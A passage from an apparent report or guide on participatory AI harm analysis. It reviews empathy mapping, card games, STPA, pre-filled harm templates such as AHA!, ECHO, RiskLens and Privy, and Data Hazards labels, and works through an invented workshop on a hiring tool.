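- **Says:** tells his family that he has done this exact job for 20 years.
- **Does:** uploads his CV at ten in the evening.
- **Hears:** gets a standard rejection by email before midnight.
- **Thinks:** that nobody can have read it, and that his age counted against him.
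- **Feels:** humiliated, and less inclined to apply again.

Next, the participants mark each entry as positive, negative or neutral, and turn the negative ones into risks. For example, they might write that older applicants give up because they can't find out why the company rejected them. They then propose mitigations, as with the wheel.

The map draws attention to experiences that a list of technical faults would omit, such as the hour at which the email arrives. But the supervisor is invented, and people who have never met anyone like him may fill the six fields with stereotypes. If the company can invite a real 58-year-old applicant, it should ask him instead. Empathy Mapping makes the most sense for stakeholders the facilitator marked as absent.

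### Card games

Games give people a role to play, which may make it easier for them to voice criticism. In *Judgment Call*, which Ballard and colleagues designed around Microsoft's ethical principles, players write imaginary product reviews from the viewpoints of different stakeholders. A one-star review might complain about a loss of privacy. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes the game as a combination of role play and design fiction that teams use to discuss trade-offs and document their reasoning. IoF2020's *Game Rules* adapts it for smart farming. In that version, three to eight players from different parts of a company spend 60 to 90 minutes writing reviews and discussing the concerns in them.

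There is more evidence on *Value Cards*, a set of teaching cards that Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) tried with 56 students in a university course on AI. The students met online in 14 groups, and each group had to recommend one of eight models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A card for each model gave its error rates. One model, for example, wrongly predicted a new offence for 15.1% of the African American defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 5.7% of the white ones.

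Some groups also received persona cards, some received checklist cards on stakeholders and impacts, and some received both. The four personas were a defendant, a community member, a judge and a fairness advocate. The defendant wanted few false predictions of reoffending, while the community member wanted the model to miss few people who would reoffend.

The average score on a quiz about error rates rose from 0.68 before the session to 0.84 a week later. Ordinary teaching may explain part of the gain, because the students had just started learning about the topic and every class used the cards, so there was no comparison group.

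The comparison between versions is more useful to a workshop organiser. Students rated how well they understood the stakeholders' perspectives on a seven-point scale:

| Cards in addition to the model cards | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 5.8 |
| Checklist | 5.0 |
| Personas | 5.7 |
| Checklist and personas | 6.3 |

The checklist alone did worst, perhaps because students spent their time working through it. Three of the four groups given both kinds of card never referred to the checklist. Personas helped some students argue from a defendant's position but made others stubborn, and one said the card "made me defensive". Each version had only three or four groups, so one unusual group could have noticeably changed an average. The ratings measure how well students thought they understood other people, which may differ from how well they actually did. Shen and colleagues did not measure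 whether any version helped students find more harms.

Widder and colleagues tested a different game, *What Could Go Wrong?*, with 16 people from four existing work teams. Players combine a card naming a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with one naming a user or an event, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts, and discuss what could happen. The random combinations led them to discuss harms they would not normally bring up at work. One player had often discussed safety with his colleagues but had never told them that he once worked on a robot that killed its operator. He told them after drawing a card that read "Random Crashes".

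The players spoke freely because the game was unconnected to their own projects, and for the same reason Widder and colleagues doubt that it would change any product. They find it more promising that some players discovered which colleagues shared their concerns. A company could use such a game as a warm-up but would still have to analyse its actual hiring tool afterwards.

### What keeps people quiet

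Brainstorming research partly explains why people stay silent in ordinary meetings. Govers and colleagues cite 1987 experiments by the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe, who found that people talking in a group produced fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Most of the loss came from production blocking, in which people forget or drop their ideas while waiting for their turn to speak. Having participants write down their ideas alone avoids this problem because nobody has to wait.

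However, a method can bring the problem back. In Govers and colleagues' workshops, one coordinator typed the group's notes, and a participant later asked for software to do this instead. Having all participants write their own notes is simpler.

Evaluation apprehension, the fear of what others will think, is a separate obstacle. Unsigned notes help if the facilitator collects and shuffles them before reading them out, and postponing criticism until the ratings also helps. In company meetings, the fear is often justified. Widder and colleagues interviewed a woman who had heard that she was "too negative at work" and was trying to hold back when she disagreed.

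Differences in status can also make participants doubt themselves or hold back. Another interviewee, who had no engineering background, described her reaction to a colleague's doubtful claim: "he's an engineer, and he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong". Some members of the activist group felt unsure of themselves for the same reason. Other participants said they spoke more freely without their managers, although one team that played with its manager said it didn't hold back. That team did ethics reviews for a living and may have been more used to criticism than most.

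Several steps can reduce deference. The organiser can leave out anyone who decides on a participant's pay. The facilitator can ask the applicants and support staff to speak before the engineers. When the group discusses whether a harm is serious, the facilitator can limit the engineers to questions of fact, such as which data the model uses. Participants can give their ratings privately, so that a senior person's opinion doesn't sway the others. Widder and colleagues suggest that a group could also begin by naming the differences in power among its members, though they add that doing so will not remove those differences. Their study did not test any of these measures, so the case for them rests on what people said about staying silent.

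### A method that depends on specialists

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, an analyst traces how the people and machines in a system control one another and looks for points where that control could fail. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the method to AI. Its four steps might go as follows for the hiring tool.

First, the analyst identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss can be the loss of anything a stakeholder values, such as a fair chance of a job. The analyst also draws a boundary around the part of the system that somebody can control, such as how recruiters use the list.

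Second, the analyst draws a control diagram. Arrows pointing down show who constrains whom, and arrows pointing up show what information comes back. Here the recruiter controls which applicants get an interview and relies on the ranked list as feedback. But if management orders recruiters to interview only the top 20, the tool in effect controls the recruiter. Rismani and colleagues found a similar reversal in a hospital warning system, which was nominally an aid for doctors but would constrain their decisions if the hospital made its use compulsory.

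The third step is to identify unsafe control actions. These are actions that cause a hazard because someone takes them, fails to take them, or takes them at the wrong time or for the wrong duration. For example, a recruiter might reject an application unread when the software has misread the file. In the fourth step, the analyst asks how this could happen. Perhaps the list shows a low rank but no warning about the file, so the recruiter wrongly believes that the applicant is weak. This explanation leads to a requirement that the tool report files it can't read.

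The method's main advantage over a wall of notes is its precision, which connects a harm to the person or team able to prevent it. But the analysis takes time, familiarity with the system and practice in thinking about control. In the published case studies, the lead author carried out the analysis, and other people supplied information or checked the results.

| AI system | Where the information came from |
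|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature infants | A meeting with the developer and a data scientist, and a published article |
| Automated insulin doses for people with diabetes | Monthly meetings over eight months with two researchers in reinforcement learning, one of whom worked on the system |
| Image generation for storyboards | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, involving developers and artists who use such models |

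Only the third case drew on a substantial group from outside development, and they were artists who already worked with AI. Half of its six listed losses were social harms, such as losses of creativity, diversity and accessibility, compared with one in four for each medical system. The artists may have contributed to that difference, but so may the subject, since anyone considering a faulty insulin pump will think of physical injury.

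People without technical training could contribute most in the first step, because they know what they stand to lose. Rismani and colleagues recommend community-based and participatory research for identifying losses. In the fourth step, a recruiter could tell the analyst how people actually use a ranked list when they are busy. A company could therefore run a workshop first and give its results to a specialist for STPA.

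### A two-hour session on the hiring tool

In this invented session, the hiring company has a prototype but has not yet decided how to use it. Seven people fill six roles:

- **Facilitator:** a researcher from outside the company, who has no stake in the launch.
- **Product manager:** explains the decision and will take the results to the head of recruitment.
- **Engineer:** describes the model and answers questions of fact.
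- **Recruiter:** knows how the team reads applications now.
- **Support worker:** answers applicants' calls and emails.
- **Applicants:** two people who have looked for work in the past year, one of them through temporary agencies. Neither has an application open with the company, so they can criticise it in front of its recruiter.

The head of recruitment does not attend. The group uses two rings of a Futures Wheel without the five categories and skips Empathy Mapping because the applicants can speak for themselves.

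| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The product manager states the decision: rank all applications, try the tool on one type of job, or drop the ranking |
| 10–20 | The engineer describes the tool, and the others ask questions |
| 20–30 | The group maps stakeholders and marks who is absent |
| 30–40 | Everyone writes direct consequences alone, on unsigned notes |
| 40–55 | The facilitator reads out the notes, and the group sorts them |
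| 55–75 | The group chooses three clusters and writes a second ring for each |
| 75–90 | Everyone rates severity and likelihood privately, then the group discusses wide gaps |
| 90–110 | The group proposes mitigations, with owners and dates |
| 110–120 | The facilitator reads back the record and says when participants will hear the outcome |

One of the first notes reads "11 employers in four years". The engineer explains that the model doesn't count employers. The recruiter asks whether it uses the length of each job. It does, so a worker whose agency sends them to a new firm every few months would look unreliable.

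The second harm appears only in the outer ring. If applicants learn that software ranks them, they will copy the wording of the job advertisement, and those who can pay for professional help will do it best. The support worker raises the third harm. Applicants already phone to ask whether a person has read their CV, and with the new tool nobody in support would be able to tell them.

| Harm | Severity / likelihood (median, 1–5) | Mitigation | Owner and date |
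|---|---|---|---|
| Agency workers miss interviews because the model treats short jobs as a weakness | 4 / 4 | Count consecutive agency jobs as one period of work, then compare agency workers' ranks with those of others | Engineer, 12 February |
| Applicants who can't pay for help with a CV drop down the list | 3 / 4 | Replace the free-form CV with set questions about skills | Product manager, 26 February |
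| Rejected applicants can't discover or correct an error | 4 / 3 | Record who read each application, and offer a second reading on request | Support worker, 26 February |

The median doesn't show that participants disagree about the third harm. Both applicants rate its severity at 5, but the engineer rates it 2, assuming that a rejected person will simply apply elsewhere. One applicant replies that many employers may soon use similar software, and that the same error could affect a person at one employer after another. The engineer then raises their rating to 3.

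The applicants also want a recruiter to read every application before any rejection. The product manager can't promise this because it would use up most of the time the tool is supposed to save. The facilitator records the request as unresolved, with both sides' reasons. The product manager agrees to send all participants the head of recruitment's answer by 5 March.

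## What does a pre-filled template add, and what can it hide?

In the invented session, participants began with blank notes, so every harm on the final record came from someone in the room. Many companies would instead give them a template, a harm analysis form with some of the content already filled in. A template can save time and remind people of harms they would have missed, but it can also make an incomplete list look finished.

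### Four kinds of form

Forms differ in how much is already filled in when the team first sees them. The table uses invented entries to show how one row of the hiring tool's harm analysis might look at that point.

| Kind of form | What the row contains on arrival | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Empty boxes for the person harmed, the harm, its rating and the mitigation | Writes everything |
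| Prompted by questions | "Which applicants might the model rank too low? What would they lose?" | Answers the questions |
| Partly filled by experts or from past incidents | "Women applying for technical posts miss interviews because most past hires were men." The rating and mitigation are empty | Decides whether the entry applies, rates it and looks for a mitigation |
| Filled by a language model | "Some applicants may face unfair bias. Likelihood: medium. Severity: high. Mitigation: audit the model regularly." | Accepts, corrects or deletes the entry |

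None of these rows mentions agency workers, whose short jobs the model would count against them. An applicant who has worked through agencies could write that down on either of the first two forms, but on the other two would have to add a row to a form that may already look complete.

The source of an entry also affects what is likely to be wrong with it. An entry from a past incident describes something that happened, though perhaps to a very different product. A language model can write an entry for any product, but the result may be too general. According to *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), models asked for AI risks often default to privacy or bias and overlook harms specific to a field. The last row of the table is hard to disagree with, but it is too general to show an engineer what to change.

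### How practitioners co-design a template

Michael Madaio and colleagues published an early example in 2020, a fairness checklist they developed with 48 practitioners. They worried that teams would misuse a checklist that didn't fit their needs. They concluded that a good one could turn improvised efforts into a regular procedure and strengthen the position of individual employees who already raised concerns, although much would depend on the company's culture. A checklist may therefore be useful even if it lists no harms the team hadn't already thought of.

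Bogucka and colleagues started their impact assessment report template from rules instead. With two compliance experts, they took excerpts from the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, and sorted them into topics that became the first version of the template. The 14 practitioners and six other compliance experts then helped revise it. They received the current version by email, along with summaries of the three documents. In the sessions, according to an earlier version of the paper, they commented on the structure, named missing information and explained how they would fill in the template for their own systems. The result is mainly a form of the second kind, with prompts that come from regulation.

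In the evaluation, the eight practitioners and five experts compared the completed report with a baseline that followed the usual structure of existing reports. They rated how complete the information was, how broadly it covered the system and its impacts, and how well the template would suit other uses and roles. Average ratings were between 3.87 and 4.12 out of 5. Participants found the new report more complete and broader than the baseline, and rated both reports as highly adaptable.

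Nobody took part as a representative of the people affected. The eight practitioners all worked at the company, and the example system was an app that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings, so some of them might one day be monitored by it. But the researchers had invited them for their work on AI. The earlier co-design group was recruited through an internal mailing list and referrals, starting with people who knew the AI Act. This is a sensible way to recruit for a compliance document, but it meant that nobody checked the form from the position of a worker whom the app labels inattentive.

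Bogucka and colleagues note that Microsoft developed its template through discussions with internal collaborators, while the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed potential users, researchers and assessment experts for its healthcare template. Many template developers publish little about how they designed their templates, and published evaluations are even rarer.

### AHA!: from a grid to 4,113 harms

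A team with a well-designed template still has to think of the harms. In *AHA!* ("Anticipating Harms of AI"), Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) tried to supply them as well. Their system used GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's, so its results are now mainly of historical interest, but its design is still influential.

AHA! starts with a grid that has a row for each stakeholder and a column for each kind of error. The researchers wrote the list of stakeholders for a hiring system themselves. It included the applicant, other applicants, the applicant's family and friends, the hiring manager and the developers. They then gave GPT-3 this list as an example to generate stakeholders for four other systems, and refined the results.

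The columns combine four distinctions:

- The system may wrongly accept someone or wrongly reject them.
- It may make the error once or repeatedly.
- The error may be egregious or of unspecified severity.
- The text may name a type of harm, such as financial strain, or leave it open.

Each cell of the grid becomes a very short, unfinished story. For example, the reader has to imagine being a qualified applicant whom the system judges unqualified, and then complete a sentence that begins "you may be harmed because". The researchers addressed the reader as "you" because crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, seemed more engaged with this version in early trials. Three crowd workers completed each story, and GPT-3 completed it three times.

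After the researchers checked for careless answers, 98 crowd workers remained. Together with GPT-3, they produced 4,113 descriptions of harm for five systems, used for hiring, loans, content moderation, monitoring workplace messages and diagnosing disease. The researchers judged only 7% of the descriptions meaningless, and crowd workers had written nearly two thirds of those. A description counted as meaningful if it described a real harm that was relevant to the system, even if that harm was unlikely.

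Buçinca and colleagues then grouped the answers into kinds of harm, such as loss of privacy or job insecurity, and calculated the average number of kinds per stakeholder from each source.

| System | Crowd workers | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of workplace messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Content moderation | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Disease diagnosis | 8.2 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
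| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Loan applications | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

Crowd workers and GPT-3 tended to find different kinds of harm, though neither found significantly more kinds than the other. Across the five systems, crowd workers wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and the demeaning portrayal of groups, while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost opportunities and well-being. For hiring, this difference was not statistically significant.

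Together, GPT-3 and the crowd identified more kinds of harm for every system than either did alone. But the combined set had roughly twice as many answers as either source, and three more answers from either one would probably have added new kinds too. The table therefore can't show how much of the gain came from mixing people with a model.

The crowd workers also shouldn't count as affected people without further evidence. When asked whether an AI system had ever harmed them, only 15% of those who answered believed one had. Most were imagining someone else's experience, as GPT-3 was in effect prompted to do.

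### What nine professionals said about AHA!

Buçinca and colleagues showed the results to nine people with experience of Responsible AI, seven from a large technology company and two from academia. Each person first listed a system's possible harms without help, then looked through the harms from AHA! for the same system.

All nine participants found plausible harms that they thought they would have missed. One had not considered the stress on content moderators and felt that they should have. Another said that people easily forget the other applicants when they assess a hiring system. But the participants did not accept every entry. One attributed the emotional harm in the hiring scenario to hiring itself, not to the software. A rejected applicant might disagree, which is a good reason not to let professionals alone decide which entries to delete.

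The nine disagreed about when a team should see the list. Some had watched untrained teams struggle to begin and wanted AHA! to be a "starting place". Others preferred to use it as a "secondary check" after the team had done its own thinking, because people might otherwise copy the entries into an assessment and stop there. One saw merit in both positions.

They also pointed out that teams still have work to do. Each system had more than 800 descriptions of harm on average. At 20 seconds each, reading them would take over four and a half hours, more than twice the length of the invented workshop. A team then has to decide which harms matter, and Buçinca and colleagues advise caution about automating that decision.

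More basically, the grid has no place for harm from a system that works as intended, because all its columns are errors. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In the invented workshop, the support worker worried that nobody could tell applicants whether a person had read their CV. This problem would exist even if the tool ranked everyone correctly, so a team could complete every cell of the AHA! grid without finding it.

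### ECHO and RiskLens

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, keep the grid but replace the errors with five kinds of bias that can lead to them. For the hiring tool, they might look like this:

- **Representation:** the training data include few women.
- **Measurement:** the model uses the length of past jobs as a stand-in for reliability.
- **Algorithmic:** the model is too simple to fit some groups of applicants well.
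- **Evaluation:** the engineers test the tool on applications that don't resemble those the company receives.
- **Deployment:** recruiters treat a ranking meant as advice as a final decision.

Each column helps a company by pointing to a stage of development where somebody could intervene. The measurement column might even lead a team to the agency workers.

Tantalaki and colleagues tried the method on hiring and on disease diagnosis. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, 251 students at two European universities each read two short stories about a biased system and chose up to two harms from a fixed list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions. Lost opportunity appeared in 58% of the answers for the job applicant when the bias came from unrepresentative data, and in 72% when it came from a faulty evaluation. It was also a leading answer for the company, which might miss good candidates.

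Most of the students came from science and technology, mainly computer science. Many will soon be applying for jobs, so they may understand an applicant's position better than experienced practitioners. But they could not add harms of their own to the list. An agency worker taking part would have had to record the problem with short jobs as "opportunity loss", without the detail an engineer needs to fix it. The researchers also left out society-wide harms, because such harms are hard to trace to one design decision.

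The links in the ECHO grid are tentative. Each story received about 16 responses, and Tantalaki and colleagues used a lenient statistical threshold to pick out links for further study. One of these links connects unrepresentative hiring data with "technology-facilitated violence" against the developer, though only 12% of respondents, about two people, chose it. A team given a grid with this entry already filled in might spend a long time trying to interpret it.

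*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) draws on past events instead of judgements. A user describes a planned product, and a language model classifies it by eight features, such as the technology, the field of use and the target users. A ranking program compares the product with 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI failures and controversies, and shows the five closest matches. A language model adds a scenario for the new product, suggests mitigations and rates the risk's likelihood, harmfulness and urgency. The user can change the ratings. RiskLens combines the third and fourth kinds of form.

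The matching can make useful connections. For an email marketing product, RiskLens retrieved a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only the wording of descriptions retrieved a case of Amazon's Alexa suggesting a dangerous challenge. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the RiskLens match in 86% of 246 such comparisons. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking program, so its preference is weaker evidence than an independent judge's would be. One RiskLens researcher judged 50 of the pairs and a second checked the judgements, which agreed with GPT-4o's in 86% of cases.

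Tang and colleagues also asked 21 graduate students and researchers, all familiar with AI, to draw a plan for assessing a product's risks. They could revise the plan after using RiskLens, and they rated the later version higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness and rigour. One said that the first judgement had been "just like a gut feeling" and that the sources had made it easier to defend. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no comparison group and that no outsider rated the plans. People often like a plan better after spending another hour on it, so the higher ratings may not be due to RiskLens.

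The participants' complaints may be the more valuable result. The first version of RiskLens had a feature for a product's target users but none for the vulnerable people it affects. For the hiring tool, it would have recorded the recruiters but not the applicants. It also had no features for national law or existing safeguards. Tang and colleagues added 13 features in response to the complaints. The omissions had determined which incidents the program retrieved, and a user who saw only the five matches could not easily have noticed them.

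A database of past incidents also has gaps, because it can include only what became public. Applicants who don't know that software ranked them can't report it. The harms that are hardest to detect are therefore likely to appear least often in a template pre-filled from such a database.

### Do given entries narrow what people see?

Anchoring is one effect that could make a pre-filled form misleading. A number that people see first pulls their later estimates towards it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls this one of the most robust and widely replicated findings in research on human decisions. Anchoring applies most directly to ratings. If a form arrives with a severity of 2, an engineer may raise it to 3 but might have chosen 4 without seeing a number.

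The other effect is fixation, in which people stay close to ideas they already have in mind. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of it from several fields. For example, people who have had a successful idea tend to propose less varied ideas afterwards because they keep features of the first one. By analogy, a team whose form begins with bias against women might then list bias against other groups and never consider what happens at the support desk.

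Some evidence from harm analysis supports this. When the AHA! stories about hiring and loans specified a financial harm, the answers contained more harms concerning money and opportunities than when the stories did not specify one. This shows that a few words can influence what people write, although they were completing a sentence about that harm and could hardly ignore it. Bogucka and colleagues also cite research by Johnson and Heidari in which students played roles in a company and used three different assessment templates. The template affected how they perceived the risks and whom they held responsible.

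But material supplied in advance can also widen people's view. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), some participants read short stories that a language model had written about how a health product might help or hurt someone. These participants spread their answers fairly evenly over 17 types of harm. Among participants who read no stories, privacy and well-being made up 79.1% of answers, so people can focus narrowly even when they are given nothing to fixate on.

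This seriously challenges the view that a blank page leaves people free to think widely. It doesn't settle the matter, because a story is not a list of entries, and a varied set of stories could produce varied answers across a group even if each reader stayed close to the story they were given. But it does suggest that the form of the material matters, because readers have to work out the harm from a story about one patient but can read it directly in a completed template row.

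In *Privy*, the closest comparison of two actual forms, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 24 practitioners who were not privacy experts to one of two versions of a privacy risk assessment. Twelve used a worksheet with questions and a table of 12 types of privacy risk. The other 12 followed the same steps in a tool that also offered a language model's suggestions. Each person described three risks of an invented product and proposed mitigations. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the results on a six-point scale without knowing which version had produced them.

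| Quality | Worksheet with questions | With a language model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the risks | 4.06 | 5.09 |
| Severity of the risks | 4.49 | 5.46 |
| Mitigations address the risks | 3.35 | 4.37 |
| Mitigations are specific to the product | 3.46 | 4.96 |
| Mitigations are practical | 3.42 | 4.42 |

The suggestions clearly improved the assessments. For mitigations, the language model produced questions rather than proposals, such as how users might delete their data, and these alone may have helped participants to be specific. For risks, participants could copy the model's text, so the experts may partly have rated the model's writing.

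The experiment can't show whether the suggestions narrowed anyone's thinking. Everyone had to submit exactly three risks from the same 12 types, so a person who thought of ten would look the same in the results as a person who thought of three. No one worked from a blank form for comparison, either. Some participants did worry about the effect. One wrote down ideas before looking at the suggestions to avoid bias, and another expected less experienced colleagues to accept the text with a "sure, this looks good".

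No published experiment in AI harm analysis appears to compare a pre-filled form directly with a blank one. Older fields that rely on such forms, such as auditing and safety engineering, may have closer tests. Researchers could run the experiment for AI without much difficulty. They could give similar groups the same hiring tool and one of the four forms, leave several known harms out of the pre-filled versions, and count how many groups found them. The total number of harms would be a poor measure, because a group given 20 entries would have 20 harms listed before it began.

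### Whom a blank page favours

The best argument for pre-filled forms is that a blank one favours people who already know what a harm analysis looks like and which words to use. In the study by Lee and colleagues, one practitioner imagined facing a blank page and thinking "Oh my God, where do I start?" Another could recognise risks such as surveillance when they saw them but would not have come up with them alone. Both build AI products for a living, so someone from the support desk, or an applicant who has never seen a risk assessment, would probably find a blank page even harder.

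A pre-filled template might level expertise by giving people examples to respond to. An engineer can list likely errors from memory, but an applicant who sees a few examples can say "that happened to me" or "you've left out my situation". The argument is plausible, but the studies described here did not test it with people like that applicant. Their participants were practitioners, researchers, students and crowd workers, and the crowd workers completed stories without seeing a finished form.

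According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, experts are particularly prone to fixation because their mental models are so stable. If engineers do most of the writing on a blank form, their habits will limit the list just as a template's authors would. Nobody will be able to see where those limits came from, whereas a template's entries are printed where people can question them.

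The order of work may matter more than the choice of template. Participants in both the AHA! and Privy studies proposed that people write down their own ideas before seeing any suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues also recommend AHA! mainly as a second check, though they accept that some teams need help to begin. Questions can help those teams start without giving them the answers.

For the hiring tool, the facilitator could hand out the unsigned notes with two or three questions, such as "What in your working life might a computer misread?" After sorting its own notes, the group would receive the pre-filled rows and look for harms it had missed. Each row should be labelled as coming from a real incident, an expert or a language model, so that participants know how much weight to give it. The likelihood and severity boxes should start empty, because the evidence of anchoring is strongest for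 those entries.

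## How can an AI system be described in plain language without losing what matters?

A description for harm analysis has to be easy to follow and still include the facts people need to identify possible harms. In the invented workshop, the engineer had ten minutes to describe the hiring tool. The group discovered the risk to agency workers only because the recruiter happened to ask whether the model used the length of each job. A fuller description would have included that fact, but an engineer trying to simplify might have left it out as a technical detail.

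### What has to be translated

People need to know what the system is for, what data it learned from, which stand-in measures it uses, what errors it makes and what its limits are. A stand-in measure, or proxy, is something a computer can count, such as the length of past jobs, used in place of something it can't, such as reliability. The wording in this table is invented.

| What people need to know | An engineer's wording | Plain wording |
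|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The model scores candidate fit to increase screening throughput | The tool puts applications in order so that recruiters can read fewer of them |
| Data | Supervised training on ten years of labelled outcomes | It learned from ten years of applications and from who got the job |
| Stand-in measure | Mean tenure is an input feature | It takes short jobs as a sign that someone is unreliable |
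| Errors | Recall is 0.6 at the shortlist threshold | Of every 10 suitable applicants, 4 don't reach the shortlist |
| Limits | Performance on out-of-distribution inputs is unknown | Nobody has tested it on applications from people who trained abroad |

Proxies, or stand-in measures, are especially easy to leave out of a description because engineers see them as just more inputs. *The Only Way is Ethics* (2024), a guide to research with language models, tells researchers to state what information they want a proxy to record. It also recommends defining labels with affected communities. For example, an agency worker could explain why having four employers in a year may be a sign of reliability.

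Describing errors is also difficult, because the simplest figure can be the least useful. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 are suitable. The tool leaves 20 suitable people off the shortlist and includes 40 unsuitable ones. That makes 60 errors in 1,000 decisions, so the company can truthfully call the tool 94% accurate. That figure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show that two in five suitable applicants miss out.

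*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people who struggle with numbers understand risks better from "3 out of 10" than from "30%". It also cites other research in which non-experts understood a model's performance much better when its table of errors used terms from the situation at hand and a flow chart showed the order in which to read it.

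### One technical choice in three versions

The company's decision to train the model on past hiring decisions could reach the recruiter in any of these forms:

- **Technical:** "We train a classifier on historical hiring outcomes."
- **Simple:** "The tool learns from our past successes to find the best people."
- **Plain and specific:** "The tool looks for people who resemble those our managers hired over the past ten years. It has no information about how well the people we rejected would have done the job."

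The technical version is accurate, but the recruiter may not see what follows from it. The simple version is easy to read but misleading, because it implies that the people hired were the best available. Only the third version connects the model to something the recruiter knows about, which is how the managers made their choices.

The recruiter might remember that the manager who filled most of the technical posts turned down anyone who asked for part-time hours, and that nearly all of these applicants were mothers. The recruiter can now predict that the tool will rank similar applicants low. The engineer would probably not have found this in the data, where each of these women appears only as "rejected".

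### Warning labels from Data Hazards

Many harms recur across projects, so a group can save time by starting with a fixed set of terms for them. Data Hazards, a community project begun in 2021, offers a set of warning labels for this purpose, modelled on the symbols for dangerous chemicals. Its founders write on the *About* page that they kept seeing the same themes in harmful technologies. They also worried that ethics committees often don't examine projects without research participants, however much those projects affect society.

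Each Data Hazards label has a picture, a title, a description, examples and a list of safety precautions. In *Proposal*, Thurlby and Di Cara began with six labels and wanted them all to have jargon-free names. These covered automated decisions, ranking or classifying people, environmental harm, existing biases, privacy, and technology that is "difficult to interpret". Version 1.0, released in March 2023, has 11 labels. In a Data Hazards overview for students, "difficult to interpret" has become "difficult to understand". The five added labels are "lacks community involvement", "danger of misuse", "may cause direct harm", "lacks informed consent" and a general "data hazard".

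Version 1.0 still appears to be current. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of data-hazards* lists nothing newer, although Di Cara and Zelenka wrote in *Using Data Hazards labels to promote better research culture*, soon after the launch, that the team was working towards version 2.

The label "ranks or classifies people" fits the hiring tool best. Its description on the *Data Hazard labels* page includes questions about what happens when a ranking is wrong, how people could game it, and what others might use it to justify. In the invented workshop, the group realised that applicants would copy the wording of the job advertisement only when they reached the outer ring of a Futures Wheel. The question about gaming might have helped them see this within a minute.

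#### How a group applies the labels

Data Hazards' *Workshop Structure* sets aside 45 minutes for a small group to discuss one project. The project's owner presents it for five minutes. The audience has a minute to think, then five minutes to ask questions, which must be factual. They can ask "What does the training data look like?" but not whether the owner thinks the work is biased. Each audience member then has five minutes to choose labels on a form.

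The audience then discusses the project for 20 minutes while the owner listens in silence. Audience members fill in the form again, and the owner describes which points resonated and which did not. This format comes from a social work technique called the reflective team. It seems well suited to a group in which an engineer could otherwise answer every worry with a technical explanation, as the city official did in Arnstein's example from Providence. The group doesn't have to agree on the labels, and comparing the two forms shows whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

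#### How workshops changed the labels

The team collected suggestions online, at conferences and in workshops, and analysed the results of five workshops before releasing version 1.0. Di Cara and Zelenka estimate that about 100 people contributed. In *Using Data Hazards to support safe and ethical digital footprint research*, Di Cara, Zelenka and colleagues report on three events at which 15 researchers discussed software that predicts people's mental health from their Twitter posts. The hazards that stood out were existing bias, privacy, misuse and a lack of community involvement.

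Participants also raised a concern more specific than any label, about the distress of workers who must annotate posts on suicide and self-harm with little support. This suggests that the labels did not limit their thinking. But all of them were researchers, from doctoral students to professors. Although they could point out that people with experience of mental illness were missing, they could not supply those people's views. The project's advice on *Identifying your audience* does list affected communities as a group to invite, separately from the project team.

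The published feedback is favourable but limited. On the project's *Examples* page, a lecturer reports that master's students in digital health found the labels easy to use and applied several to each project. The students understood "high environmental cost" but did not know how to measure it or what would count as high. A second lecturer writes that students began talking very quickly, which is useful for a subject that people find hard to start discussing. Both lecturers chose to use the labels, and one is a founder, so their accounts provide little evidence of how the labels would work for applicants or support staff.

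Thurlby and Di Cara also warn in their proposal that the labels are for research that isn't ready for deployment. By the time a technology is ready, they write, the people it will affect should take part in creating it. The Turing Way's later guide for researchers, *How to use the Data Hazards project*, recommends using the labels early in research but allows them at any stage. The hiring company could still use them on its prototype, but only in addition to inviting applicants to take part.

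### Vocabularies for the public

Data Hazards aims mainly to help data scientists and other technical researchers think about ethics. Someone who has been harmed needs a different starting point from the label "Automates decision making", which describes the technology. A rejected applicant, for example, will probably talk first about lost wages or an insult.

AIAAIC, whose collection of incidents supplies RiskLens, also publishes a taxonomy that sorts harms into named types for a general audience. Bogucka and colleagues mention two other aids for people without technical training. The *Atlas of AI Risks* is an interactive map of AI uses, with their risks, benefits, mitigations and any related incidents. *AI Failure Cards* show real failures as comic strips and prompt readers to suggest ways to prevent them.

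The words used to describe an AI system determine what people can look up. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) fits concerns from researchers and lay people into an existing taxonomy for language models. The taxonomy's "information hazards" category includes privacy, consent, surveillance and data breaches. An applicant whose CV has leaked would know to search for "data breach" but probably not "information hazard". A public taxonomy can keep the expert category for counting cases, as long as people can find it using their own words.

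### The impact assessment card

Labels warn about a type of problem but don't describe a particular system. Bogucka and colleagues tried to describe one on a single page with their impact assessment card, a short counterpart to the report template that mostly the same team had developed a year earlier.

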